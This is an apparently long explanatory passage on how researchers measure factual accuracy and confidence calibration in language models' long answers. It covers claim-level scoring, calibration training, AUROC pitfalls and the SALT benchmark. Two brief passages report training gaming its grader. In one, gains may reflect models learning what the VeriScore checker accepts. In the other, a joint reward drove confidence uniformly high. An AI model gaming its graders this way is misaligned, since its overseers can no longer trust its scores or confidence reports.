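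The conclusion also seems to conflict with the poor calibration of agreement on SimpleQA. Part of the difference is probably because SimpleQA selected questions that models had got wrong. The yes-or-no format may also contribute. With four options per question, a model that rejected every option would give perfectly consistent answers and be right 75% of the time, whereas a model that repeats a wrong name is consistent but never right.

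Müller and colleagues say that repeated errors, ambiguous questions and grouping mistakes could make agreement misleading. They found no sign that any of these was widespread in their tests, but they expect grouping to be harder when answers are fully open-ended. They label only the final verdict or number, so a response that reaches the right number through a false statement counts as right.

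## Long answers checked claim by claim

To catch a false statement in a longer answer, researchers have to grade the answer's statements one at a time. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did this in *FActScore* for biographies written by language models. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a sentence is often too large to grade as simply right or wrong. They graded atomic claims instead, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information.

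### From a biography to a score

The method, as researchers now use it, has five steps:

1. A model writes a biography of a named person.
2. A second model splits the text into atomic claims.
3. The second model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with the person's name.
4. A checker, usually another model, looks up passages in Wikipedia and decides whether they support the claim.
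5. A program computes the share of claims that have support.

The original version had no separate rewriting step. A later pipeline, from *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), limits each claim to 15 words and replaces all pronouns.

Min and colleagues first had human checkers assess the claims in model-written biographies of 183 people. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are now obsolete, but two patterns in their errors are relevant to self-monitoring. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in the text, probably because later facts are less common in training text and because early errors lead to further ones.

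Here is a biography of an invented botanist: "Marta Velden was a Dutch botanist. She was born in Delft in 1902 and studied at Leiden, where she met her husband. She won a national science prize in 1951 and died in Utrecht." The table lists its eight claims, each with a confidence score.

| Claim | Confidence | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Velden was Dutch | 90% | Yes |
| Marta Velden was a botanist | 90% | Yes |
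| Marta Velden was born in Delft | 60% | Yes |
| Marta Velden was born in 1902 | 30% | No |
| Marta Velden studied at Leiden | 90% | No |
| Marta Velden met her husband at Leiden | 30% | No |
| Marta Velden won a national science prize in 1951 | 60% | Yes |
| Marta Velden died in Utrecht | 90% | Yes |

Five of the eight claims have support, so the score is 62.5%. For the ECE, the claims fall into three groups. The four claims at 90% are right 75% of the time, the two at 60% are always right, and the two at 30% are always wrong:

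ECE = 4/8 × 0.15 + 2/8 × 0.40 + 2/8 × 0.30 = 0.25

Pairing each of the five right claims with each of the three wrong ones gives 15 pairs. The right claim has the higher confidence in ten pairs, the wrong claim has it in two, and three are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 11.5/15, or 0.77.

A reader who knows only that the biography is 62.5% accurate can't tell which three claims to distrust. Given a score for each claim, the reader can delete those below 50%. This removes two false claims and leaves the biography 83% accurate, but the false claim about Leiden remains because its score is 90%.

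The share of supported claims also ignores what a biography leaves out. A text that gave only Velden's nationality and profession would score 100%. LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts for long answers, 38 topics of which concern particular objects, therefore uses a score that also rewards length. *HalluLens* (2025) describes this score, F1@K, as a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of claims with support. For recall, a researcher chooses the number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

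recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

With K set to 10, Velden's full biography scores 0.56, the version without the two doubtful claims scores 0.63, and the two-claim version scores 0.33. The score depends heavily on the choice of K. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on LongFact with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178.

### Where a claim's confidence comes from

Token probabilities are available for the original text but not for the claims rewritten from it. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) therefore uses a model to find the words in the biography that each claim came from, and takes the length-normalised probability of those words as the claim's confidence. This takes little compute, but claims matched to the same words get the same score. If both claims about Velden's birth were matched to the whole sentence, they would score the same even though the place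 was right and the year wrong. The method also counts uncertainty about phrasing as uncertainty about facts.

Claim-conditioned probability avoids the second problem because it ignores alternatives that only change the wording. Length also causes less trouble than it did for Müller and colleagues, because a single claim involves few tokens. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compared six token-based scores on eight subjects, from biographies to landmarks. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each score picked out claims. Claim-conditioned probability did best for all three models, with areas of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.24, compared with 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 for random scores.

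The same researchers used these scores to delete doubtful claims with a statistical guarantee. They took texts whose claims were already labeled true or false and found, for each text, how strict a cutoff had to be to remove every false claim. A cutoff strict enough for 90% of those texts should leave no false claims in at least 90% of new texts of the same kind. The guarantee holds only on average. A single cutoff for Mistral 7B was stricter than necessary for texts about inventions and too lax for texts about landmarks, so the researchers adjusted it to each prompt. The method can also delete a whole text, because a text with no claims left counts as free of errors. In Velden's biography, one of the claims with the highest confidence is false, so any cutoff that removes it deletes all eight claims.

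Another approach is to ask a model separately whether each claim is true, as with P(True). When Min and colleagues tried this, ChatGPT without access to Wikipedia accepted 90.1% of the claims in biographies it had written, although people had found 58.3% to be supported. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, it accepted 65.1%. Farquhar and colleagues instead resampled answers to questions about each claim and measured their semantic entropy. This does not require the model to judge whether the claim is true, but it takes far more computing.

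Researchers can also train a classifier on a model's internal signals. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a simple classifier for Qwen3-8B, trained on 256 examples from biographies, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies from the same source. On eight other datasets, including a second set of biographies, it averaged 0.62.

### Models that rate their own sentences and claims

A model can also write a confidence score beside each sentence as it goes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained two open models to add a number from 0 to 10. GPT-4o, using search results or Wikipedia, graded how much of each test sentence was correct. If f is the correct share of a sentence and c the model's confidence, both between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is:

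f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

This score is highest when c equals f, and confident errors lower it sharply. For a completely false sentence, a confidence of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a confidence of 0.9 scores −2.30.

The researchers trained the models on other subjects and then tested them on FActScore's 183 people. To keep the comparison fair, they had the models rate sentences in a fixed text. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The calibration error is a version of ECE for partly correct text, and the last column is the rank correlation between confidence and correctness.

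| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| P(True), no training | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| LUQ, agreement among sampled texts | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, imitation of examples only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, trained with the reward above | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, trained on pairs of good and bad ratings | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

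The reward cut the calibration error to a seventh of LUQ's, but LoVeC ranked sentences hardly any better than LUQ. LoVeC's advantages over sampling are therefore mostly better calibration and speed, as it ran about 20 times faster. Adding LUQ's scores to LoVeC's raised the rank correlation by about five points, so the two probably use partly different information. On test questions from the same set as the training data, simply prompting the untrained model gave a calibration error of 0.060, compared with 0.215 for LUQ, but a rank correlation of only 0.09.

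In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) assigned confidence to individual claims instead of sentences. Their method, CURE, trains a model to reason first and then list atomic claims, each with a confidence score. A program can drop the claims that score below a cutoff before the model writes the final answer. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B before CURE training, scored by token probabilities, with the trained version, scored by its stated confidence.

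| Test | Accuracy, untrained → trained | AUROC, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% → 90.2% | 0.591 → 0.669 |
| Biographies | 45.7% → 65.9% | 0.691 → 0.676 |

On the biographies, the trained model made far fewer errors but was no better at identifying them, and its ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's better figures to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That may explain the ECE, but not the AUROC, which depends only on how the claims rank by confidence. The two versions also wrote different claims, and the trained model's remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

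Liu and Wang also tried to reward accuracy and calibration at the same time. About 95% of the model's confidence scores then rose above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were right, so high confidence on everything earned a good reward. This kind of training also compares whole responses, and differences in which claims were right outweighed differences in calibration. Liu and Wang had more success when they first trained confidence on pairs of responses that contained the same claims with different confidence scores, and then rewarded accuracy without letting that reward affect the confidence scores.

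*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratings into the model's reasoning. The model marks each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and is trained to leave the unreliable content out of its answer. The main measure combines precision and recall in the same way as LongFact's. On biographies, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.2 to 61.1 points and Qwen3-14B from 43.5 to 54.7. Training without the marks gave 55.7 and 48.1, so the marks account for roughly half of the gain, and the rest came from learning to write more cautious answers. Changing some marks from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, which is good evidence that the model uses the marks.

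Giving the model evidence helped much more than training it to monitor itself. Qwen3-8B's biography score rose from 39.9 to 49.7 with this training, but to 84.4 when the untrained model received retrieved documents. Both teams used VeriScore, a claim checker, both to label training data and to grade the tests, so some of the gains may come from the models learning what VeriScore accepts.

### What distorts the count

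The number of claims depends on how finely a program splits the text. A finer splitter could divide Velden's prize into "won a national science prize" and "won it in 1951", and add a claim that she had a husband. If all three are true, seven of ten claims have support and the score rises from 62.5% to 70%, although the biography is the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the splitting method, and that a higher score does not indicate better splitting. Even with a single method, two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

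Tools that split long answers into claims rarely misstate the text. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that contradicted its source and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how, when text is split too little, the checker can accept a compound claim even though the evidence supports only part of it. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to each claim to preserve context, but checking every component can be too strict and raise false alarms.

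Some claims can't be verified, and "not supported" is not the same as false. Min and colleagues looked again at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims:

- A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them.
- Seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because it didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if true.
- Five were subjective.
- Three were labeling mistakes.
- One was irrelevant, and one involved an error in Wikipedia itself.

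VeriScore, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, deals with part of this problem by extracting only verifiable claims. Scores still depend on the evidence used to check those claims. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that write long responses, and their ranking changed. *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia had little effect on LongFact. Counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, though a correlation can stay high even if every count shifts in the same direction.

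Claims from the same text are not independent. If Velden never studied at Leiden, she can't have met her husband there as a fellow student, so one mistake probably counts twice. With a correlation of only 0.1 between claims in the same text, thirty claims from one biography give about as much information as eight independent claims. Error bars that ignore this correlation will be much too narrow.

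Pooling claims from many biographies can also inflate AUROC. Suppose half the claims are about famous people and are right 80% of the time, and the other half are about obscure people and are right 16% of the time, which are ChatGPT's accuracies at the two extremes of fame. A score that reflects only fame would have an AUROC of 0.82, even though it would give every claim in a biography the same score.

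Vague or trivial text can score well too, because an atomic claim such as "Marta Velden was a person" is easily supported. *Core* (2024) counts only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of methods that produce long responses by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more general requests.

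Finally, the checker makes mistakes. The best versions of Min and colleagues' automatic checker gave scores within two percentage points of the human scores, but partly because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller Llama-based checker, but its overall scores could be further from the human ones because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. A checker that is good enough to compare models' accuracy may therefore be too unreliable for testing their confidence, because that requires the right label on each claim.

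*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 100 claims about 20 people and a Claude model marked 20 of the claims as contradicted by Wikipedia. On inspection, 15 of those 20 labels were wrong. Without the inspection, most of the errors that the confidence score was tested on would not have been errors, and such label noise pulls AUROC toward 0.5. The researchers inspected only the claims marked as contradicted, so they would have missed any false claims that the checker had accepted.

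Human labels are also imperfect. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026) disagreed with 36 of 200 labels in an existing benchmark, and the researchers judged that 32 of those disagreements probably came from faulty or debatable labels. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of dialogue turns.

### Grades instead of right and wrong

Splitting an answer into claims suits biographies, but a summary or an explanation can also be unclear or incomplete, and no single claim would show this. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) graded the whole answer on a scale, such as 0 to 5. They point out that "50% confident" is ambiguous for such an answer. It could mean certainty that half of the answer is right, or an equal chance that the answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. LoVeC's sentence scores have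 the same ambiguity.

One solution is to replace the single confidence number with a probability for every grade. A model that is sure its answer is half right would put all its probability on the middle of the scale, while a model that thinks its answer is equally likely to be completely right or completely wrong would put half on each end. The correctness label can also be a distribution, because graders may reasonably disagree.

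The researchers obtained a model's distribution in two ways. They asked it to grade its own answer repeatedly and counted how often each grade came up, or they sampled other answers and counted how similar each was to the original. They then computed ECE separately for each grade s and weighted the results by how often the grade occurred:

ECE-M = Σₛ (share of answers with grade s) × ECEₛ

This is the calibration error in the LoVeC results. If an answer deserves a grade of 5, this measure penalizes putting all the probability on 4 as much as putting it all on 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the average grade a model predicts and the average grade it receives.

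The better method depended on the task. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, similarity between samples had an ECE-M of 0.183 and a correlation of 0.47, averaged over five older models. Self-grading had an ECE-M of 0.290 and a correlation of 0.16. On news summaries, self-grading had an ECE-M of 0.152 and similarity had 0.645, probably because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot. Grading whole answers avoids the problems of splitting them into claims, but it doesn't show where an answer is wrong, and it depends even more on the grader's judgment. Huang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the grader, and they note that it tends to favor longer answers.

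### Scoring a text by what a reader concludes from it

The measures so far count a false claim as false whether the model states it flatly or hedges it with "probably". Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging a text by the forecasts a reader makes from it. After reading the text, the reader gets a question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those forecasts are calibrated.

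During training, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer:

score = ln f(correct answer)

Suppose the question is where Marta Velden studied, and the truth is Utrecht. If the biography states that she studied at Leiden, a trusting reader puts 100% on Leiden and nothing on Utrecht, and the score is minus infinity. If it says "she probably studied at Leiden, though it may have been Utrecht", the reader might put 70% on Leiden and 25% on Utrecht, and the score is ln 0.25, or −1.39. If Leiden had been right, the hedged version would have scored −0.36 instead of 0. On average, the score is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones, so needless hedging also lowers it. Vague text scores badly too, because a reader who learns only that Velden "studied botany" can't put much probability on any one university.

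Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model condensed them into one paragraph whose confidence statements matched how often each claim had appeared, and Llama learned to imitate such paragraphs.
2. Llama then wrote new paragraphs on subjects from TriviaQA. A program that stood in for the reader extracted the possible answers to a related question and gave each one a probability, and Llama received the logarithmic score as its reward.

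The first stage expresses agreement among samples as verbal confidence, so a false claim that the model repeats in every sample will start out with high confidence. The second stage can correct this because the reward depends on the right answer.

The researchers evaluated the model by the ECE of the reader's forecasts, because a single fully confident error makes the average logarithmic score infinite. The trained model had a much lower ECE than a version trained only for accuracy, and was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on TriviaQA and for simulated readers on other trivia, science and biomedical questions. The forecasts also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model had not simply learned to state its average accuracy. Its ECE was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge.

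Band and colleagues also tested the model on 500 biographies, a task it had not been trained on. They split the texts into claims and checked them much as Min and colleagues had, but they also had to turn each claim's hedge into a number. They used Claude 2 to read off stated percentages and to convert phrases such as "I believe" with the help of a list from a 1990 study of how people interpret such words. The calibrated model again had a lower ECE than the versions that expressed no confidence, and its claims were more accurate. The researchers attribute part of the higher accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Scoring the reader's forecasts would penalize such claims, but counting supported claims does not.

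Hedged text can be awkward to score. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa. The sentence rightly expresses uncertainty, but a reader who splits the probability between the two countries it mentions assigns none to South Africa.

The method also rests on assumptions about readers. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. A doctor reading a machine-written case report would not do that, and might discount some statements and overlook some hedges. The score also covers only the questions readers are given, so a false claim that no question touches doesn't affect it. Readers also have to understand hedges in roughly the same way. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same biography can't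 be calibrated for both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedging phrase by a range of perceived confidence instead of one number, though it estimates the ranges with language models, not people.

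## Long answers that can be checked exactly

A biography's score depends on how a program splits the text, what evidence the checker uses, and how readers understand hedges. Amit and colleagues avoided these sources of error by choosing tasks with only one right answer. In their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a program generates each problem and computes the full answer before the model starts writing. The program can generate new problems without limit, so models can't have memorized the answers.

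### Six tasks and an exact rule

| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from given formulas, with its value | 400 | 8,410 |
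| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a string (A and T swap, C and G swap) | 300 | 28,972 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colors, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

The model marks off its final answer, and a program splits it at commas or spaces into evaluation units, such as single matrix entries. A unit is right only if it is identical to the unit in the same position in the correct answer. The program can also grade larger pieces, which the paper calls lines, such as a row of a matrix. It ignores any reasoning before the final answer.

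Suppose a model multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6, 7) and (8, 9, 10), and gets one entry wrong.

| | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 21, 24, 27 | 21, 24, 27 |
| Row 2 | 47, 54, 61 | 47, 56, 61 |

The entry 56 is wrong and should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 9 = 54. Five of the six entries are right (83%), one of the two lines is right (50%), and the answer as a whole is wrong. Each entry gets a confidence score computed from the probabilities of its tokens. If the model is good at detecting its own errors, 56 will have the lowest score.

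The paper mainly measures accuracy by precision, the share of the units a model wrote that are correct. Average precision was 68.0% on code, 39.5% on logic and 37.8% on DNA. The DNA task requires a model to keep track of its position in a long string of letters, but not to know any biology.

Some of the answers are short. A matrix product has fewer than three units on average, compared with 97 for a DNA answer. The paper gives its six tasks equal weight when averaging results, so the matrix products count as much as the DNA strings.

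### Pooled and within-answer AUROC

AUROC compares right units with wrong ones, and Amit and colleagues calculate it in two ways. Pooled AUROC, which they call macro-AUROC, compares units from all the answers to a task. Within-answer AUROC, or micro-AUROC, compares only units from the same answer. Anyone looking for the wrong entry in a particular matrix needs a score with a high within-answer AUROC.

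The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard problem, and each answer has 20 units.

| Problem | Right units | Confidence in each | Wrong units | Confidence in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 88% | 2 | 90% |
| Hard | 4 | 28% | 16 | 30% |

In both answers, every wrong unit has higher confidence than every right one, so the within-answer AUROC is 0. Pooling the units gives 22 right and 18 wrong, or 396 right-wrong pairs. In 288 of these, the right unit comes from the easy problem and the wrong unit from the hard one, so the right unit has the higher confidence. The pooled AUROC is 288/396, or 0.73. This score looks good because it reflects which problem is harder, but it would mislead anyone trying to find the errors within either answer.

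Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this, which he applies to repeated attempts at the same problem. It works equally well for units of the same answer:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-answer AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-answer AUROC

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both units come from the same answer. In the example, λ is 100/396, or about 0.25. With 300 answers of equal length, λ can't exceed 1/300, so the pooled figure barely measures whether a score can find the errors within an answer.

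SALT reduces this problem slightly by computing AUROC separately for each task before averaging. A model therefore can't raise its score by being more confident about code than about DNA, though it still can by being more confident about an easy DNA string than a hard one.

Real confidence scores show the same gap. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models answer 258 mathematics and science questions many times each. They scored every response by how strongly the model favored its most likely token over the twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole response. The score separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.80 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.58 among responses to the same question. Much of the pooled figure seems to come from questions that a model always or never got right. On a related measure that left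 those questions out, the score was only slightly better at comparing questions (0.67) than at comparing responses to one question (0.62), and the difference could be due to chance.

Bulut found a more extreme case when he reconstructed a published method that uses the first few tokens of a model's answer to predict whether the model will solve the problem. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than guessing. The method had apparently learned to recognize hard problems but not to tell how an attempt was going.

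Pooling can also change which confidence method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that a method can score best on pooled data by "ranking the easiest examples first" but do worse within each part of the data.

### Finding the wrong unit

Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, 15 of them trained to reason. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced. For single units, many models had a within-answer AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Scores at the lower end of that range are useless for finding errors, and even those at the upper end rank a right unit above a wrong one in only seven of ten comparisons.

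Confidence separated right lines from wrong lines more clearly. In a summary for general readers, Amit and colleagues write that a model may distinguish riskier lines from safer ones but fail to pinpoint the wrong item. However, the comparison behind this uses pooled AUROC, which could partly reflect a better ability to separate easy problems from hard ones. It therefore doesn't establish that models can find the wrong line within an answer.

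The advantage of lines also varied by task. It was small for DNA and much larger for words collection. The researchers suggest that the position rule partly explains this, but they don't claim to have a full explanation. If a model leaves out one color, the colors after it are all in the wrong position, so the program marks them wrong even though the model may be rightly confident that they appear in the passage.

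Scores based on token probabilities did better than P(True) and stated percentages on both calibration and discrimination. P(True) and stated percentages may have been at a disadvantage because the model had to judge all the units of an answer in one prompt, and rating 97 DNA letters at once is an odd request. The plain probability of a unit's tokens, without a correction for length, discriminated best. The correction may remove useful information here, because a longer number offers more chances to make a mistake.

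Calibration got worse as answers went on. With the average token probability as the confidence score, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, so ECE probably rose because the models' confidence did not fall with accuracy.

Rescaling the scores can repair much of this. The most effective method sorted scores into bins and replaced each one with the share of correct units in its bin, measured on separate data. This gave the lowest ECE, which stayed low throughout the answer except at the start. But it made AUROC worse, because units in the same bin have the same score and can't be ranked against each other. The paper reports each measure with whichever rescaling suits it best, so one set of scores may not achieve both the ECE and the AUROC it reports.

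### How early mistakes spread

Because the program grades every unit, Amit and colleagues could measure how accuracy changed over the course of an answer. When the earlier units were all correct, the later ones usually were too, but when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later units were right only about half the time.

This pattern doesn't prove that early mistakes cause later ones. A hard problem will produce errors throughout the answer, even if none of them affects the others. The position rule can also create the pattern. If a model skips one letter of a DNA string, every later letter is one place too early, and only about a quarter of them will match by chance.

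The researchers therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task. They took a model's answer up to a certain point, replaced some right letters with random wrong ones or some wrong letters with right ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They compared this letter with the one the same model wrote after the unaltered text. Replacing letters one for one keeps the length the same, so the changes themselves don't shift later letters out of place.

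Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by an average of 23 percentage points, and repairing them raised it by 12. Accuracy over the whole earlier answer had about twice the effect of accuracy in the last ten letters. Like other planted errors, random wrong letters may affect a model differently from its own mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge.

Logic can't explain this effect, because the right letter at each position depends on only one letter of the input. In contrast, when a model wrongly names Sydney as the seat of government and then describes parliament's move from there, the second error follows from the first. A DNA model may use the letters it has already written to keep its place in the string, and wrong letters would make that harder.

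*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more general reason: models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. In the experiment, a model received a word at each turn, looked up its number in a supplied list and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with versions containing a chosen share of mistakes.

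The more inserted mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models that didn't reason first were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. A reply counted as right if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

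Models do carry some errors forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. After about 100 records, he changed the number in the model's latest reply to ten more than the correct count. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

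Under SALT's rule, every count after the change would be wrong, although the model added one correctly each time. Token probability is unlikely to reveal such an error, because 112 is the obvious number after 111 even if 111 was wrong. This may be one reason confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

Reasoning seems to protect models from their earlier mistakes in some settings. The Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the earlier replies contained. In SALT, even reasoning models had poor accuracy after early mistakes. These findings are compatible, because the SALT comparison between reasoning and ordinary models did not alter any earlier units, so the poor accuracy may be due to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 models also worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers, whereas a model in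 SALT writes its final answer in one go.

Amit and colleagues conclude that earlier mistakes are the main cause of later ones, and that length has a further effect that levels off, with most of it appearing within the first 67 units. In their statistical model, when everything written so far is right, the chance that the next letter is right falls from 92% at the start of an answer to about 23% at the greatest lengths. This is an estimate from the data rather than an experimental result, because the researchers did not vary length independently.

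### What reasoning does to confidence

Amit and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning by comparing models of the same design and size, one trained to reason and the other only to follow instructions. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to reason in writing before it answers. They report that reasoning improved precision by 78% and ECE by 61%, but lowered AUROC by 23%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.62.

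The paper's appendix gives median changes that are much smaller for ECE and AUROC.

| Compared with an ordinary model and prompt | Reduction in ECE | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reason | 16% | 5% |
| Model trained to reason, with chain-of-thought prompt | 21% | 11.6% |

A median fall of 5% would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.76. Chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered AUROC by about 2%. AUROC fell in each case, but the typical loss from reasoning is far smaller than 23%.

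Reasoning seems to improve ECE by raising accuracy. The researchers used one regression to estimate how much reasoning raises precision, and another to estimate how ECE depends on both precision and reasoning. Reasoning lowered ECE by about 0.10 through its effect on precision. At a given level of precision, it raised ECE by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also used 35 ordinary models to predict ECE from precision. Nine reasoning models were, if anything, slightly worse calibrated than predicted, with an ECE 0.039 higher on average.

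This fits how ECE is calculated, since ECE falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate. But the regressions are only rough evidence, because they assume a straight-line relationship between precision and ECE, and the same paper found a V-shaped one. ECE fell as precision rose to about 60%, then rose again among the 16 models above that level. One of the paper's rescaling methods could produce such a V by itself, because it keeps average confidence near 50% regardless of accuracy.

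*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) is more favorable to reasoning. It found that ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, and it attributes the gain to the reasoning itself. That study measured the confidence models express, whereas SALT's best scores come from token probabilities. A model that has considered several answers may be able to say it is unsure even if it then writes its chosen answer with high probability.

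This could also help explain why AUROC falls. A reasoning model has often worked out the answer before the part that SALT scores, so in that part it may only be copying the answer from its reasoning, and it can copy a wrong number as easily as a right one. But the final answer still contains some information about errors. Zhou and colleagues found that for four of their five reasoning models, the tokens of the final answer separated right from wrong responses to the same question better than the reasoning did.

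The paper also leaves unclear which ability gets worse. Its main measure of discrimination is AUROC for lines pooled across answers, which could fall because reasoning models are worse at recognizing hard problems, even if they are no worse at finding the errors within an answer.

### Exact labels and their limits

The case for SALT rests largely on the damage that grading errors do elsewhere. For random errors, Amit and colleagues arrive at the same pull toward 0.5 that affects short answers. They also calculate a worst case, in which the errors fall on the units with the most extreme scores. Suppose half of N units are right, and the unit with the highest confidence is one of them. It wins its comparison with each of the N/2 wrong units. If the grader wrongly labels it as an error, those N/2 wins disappear, out of about N²/4 pairs in total, and AUROC falls by about 2/N. With e such errors:

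largest change in AUROC ≈ 2e/N

If 10% of the labels are wrong, AUROC could be off by as much as 0.2, even for a confidence score no better than guessing.

SALT applies its grading rule without error, but the rule can mark correct work as wrong. If a model omits 24 from the matrix above and writes 21, 27, 47, 54, 61, only the 21 is in the right position. Precision is 20%, although all five numbers belong in the answer. One omission therefore produces four labels that many readers would dispute. Such labels could make within-answer AUROC look worse and contribute to the rise in ECE toward the end of answers.

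The researchers tested an alternative that lines up the two sequences to maximize matches, allowing for gaps. Precision rose across the tasks, most of all in logic, which confirms that such shifts happen. The researchers kept the strict rule because a right number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number, and because realignment can hide missing or extra units. They accept that realignment may be better for studies of factual recall, where order matters less.

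This reply is convincing for matrices but less so for a list of colors, where one missing color would hardly make a reader reject the rest. The paper's example is also faulty. The correct answer in it is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, and the model writes 1, 3. The paper says that realignment lowers precision from 50% to 40%, but by its own definition precision would rise to 100%, because both numbers the model wrote would then have a match.

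A larger limitation is that none of the six tasks resembles writing ordinary prose. A model writing a biography chooses which facts to include and how to word them, and can leave out what it doesn't know. SALT removes these choices to get exact labels. Most of its tasks also test how carefully a model processes supplied information rather than what it knows about the world, and a model that can run code could do several of them perfectly.

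Amit and colleagues present SALT as a complement to tests of free text. They chose tasks in which units depend on the rest of the problem in different ways. A DNA letter depends on one letter of the input, a matrix entry depends on a whole row and column, and a logical conclusion sometimes depends on earlier ones. They also report that models rank in much the same order by precision on SALT as they do on established tests, with correlations of 0.84 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

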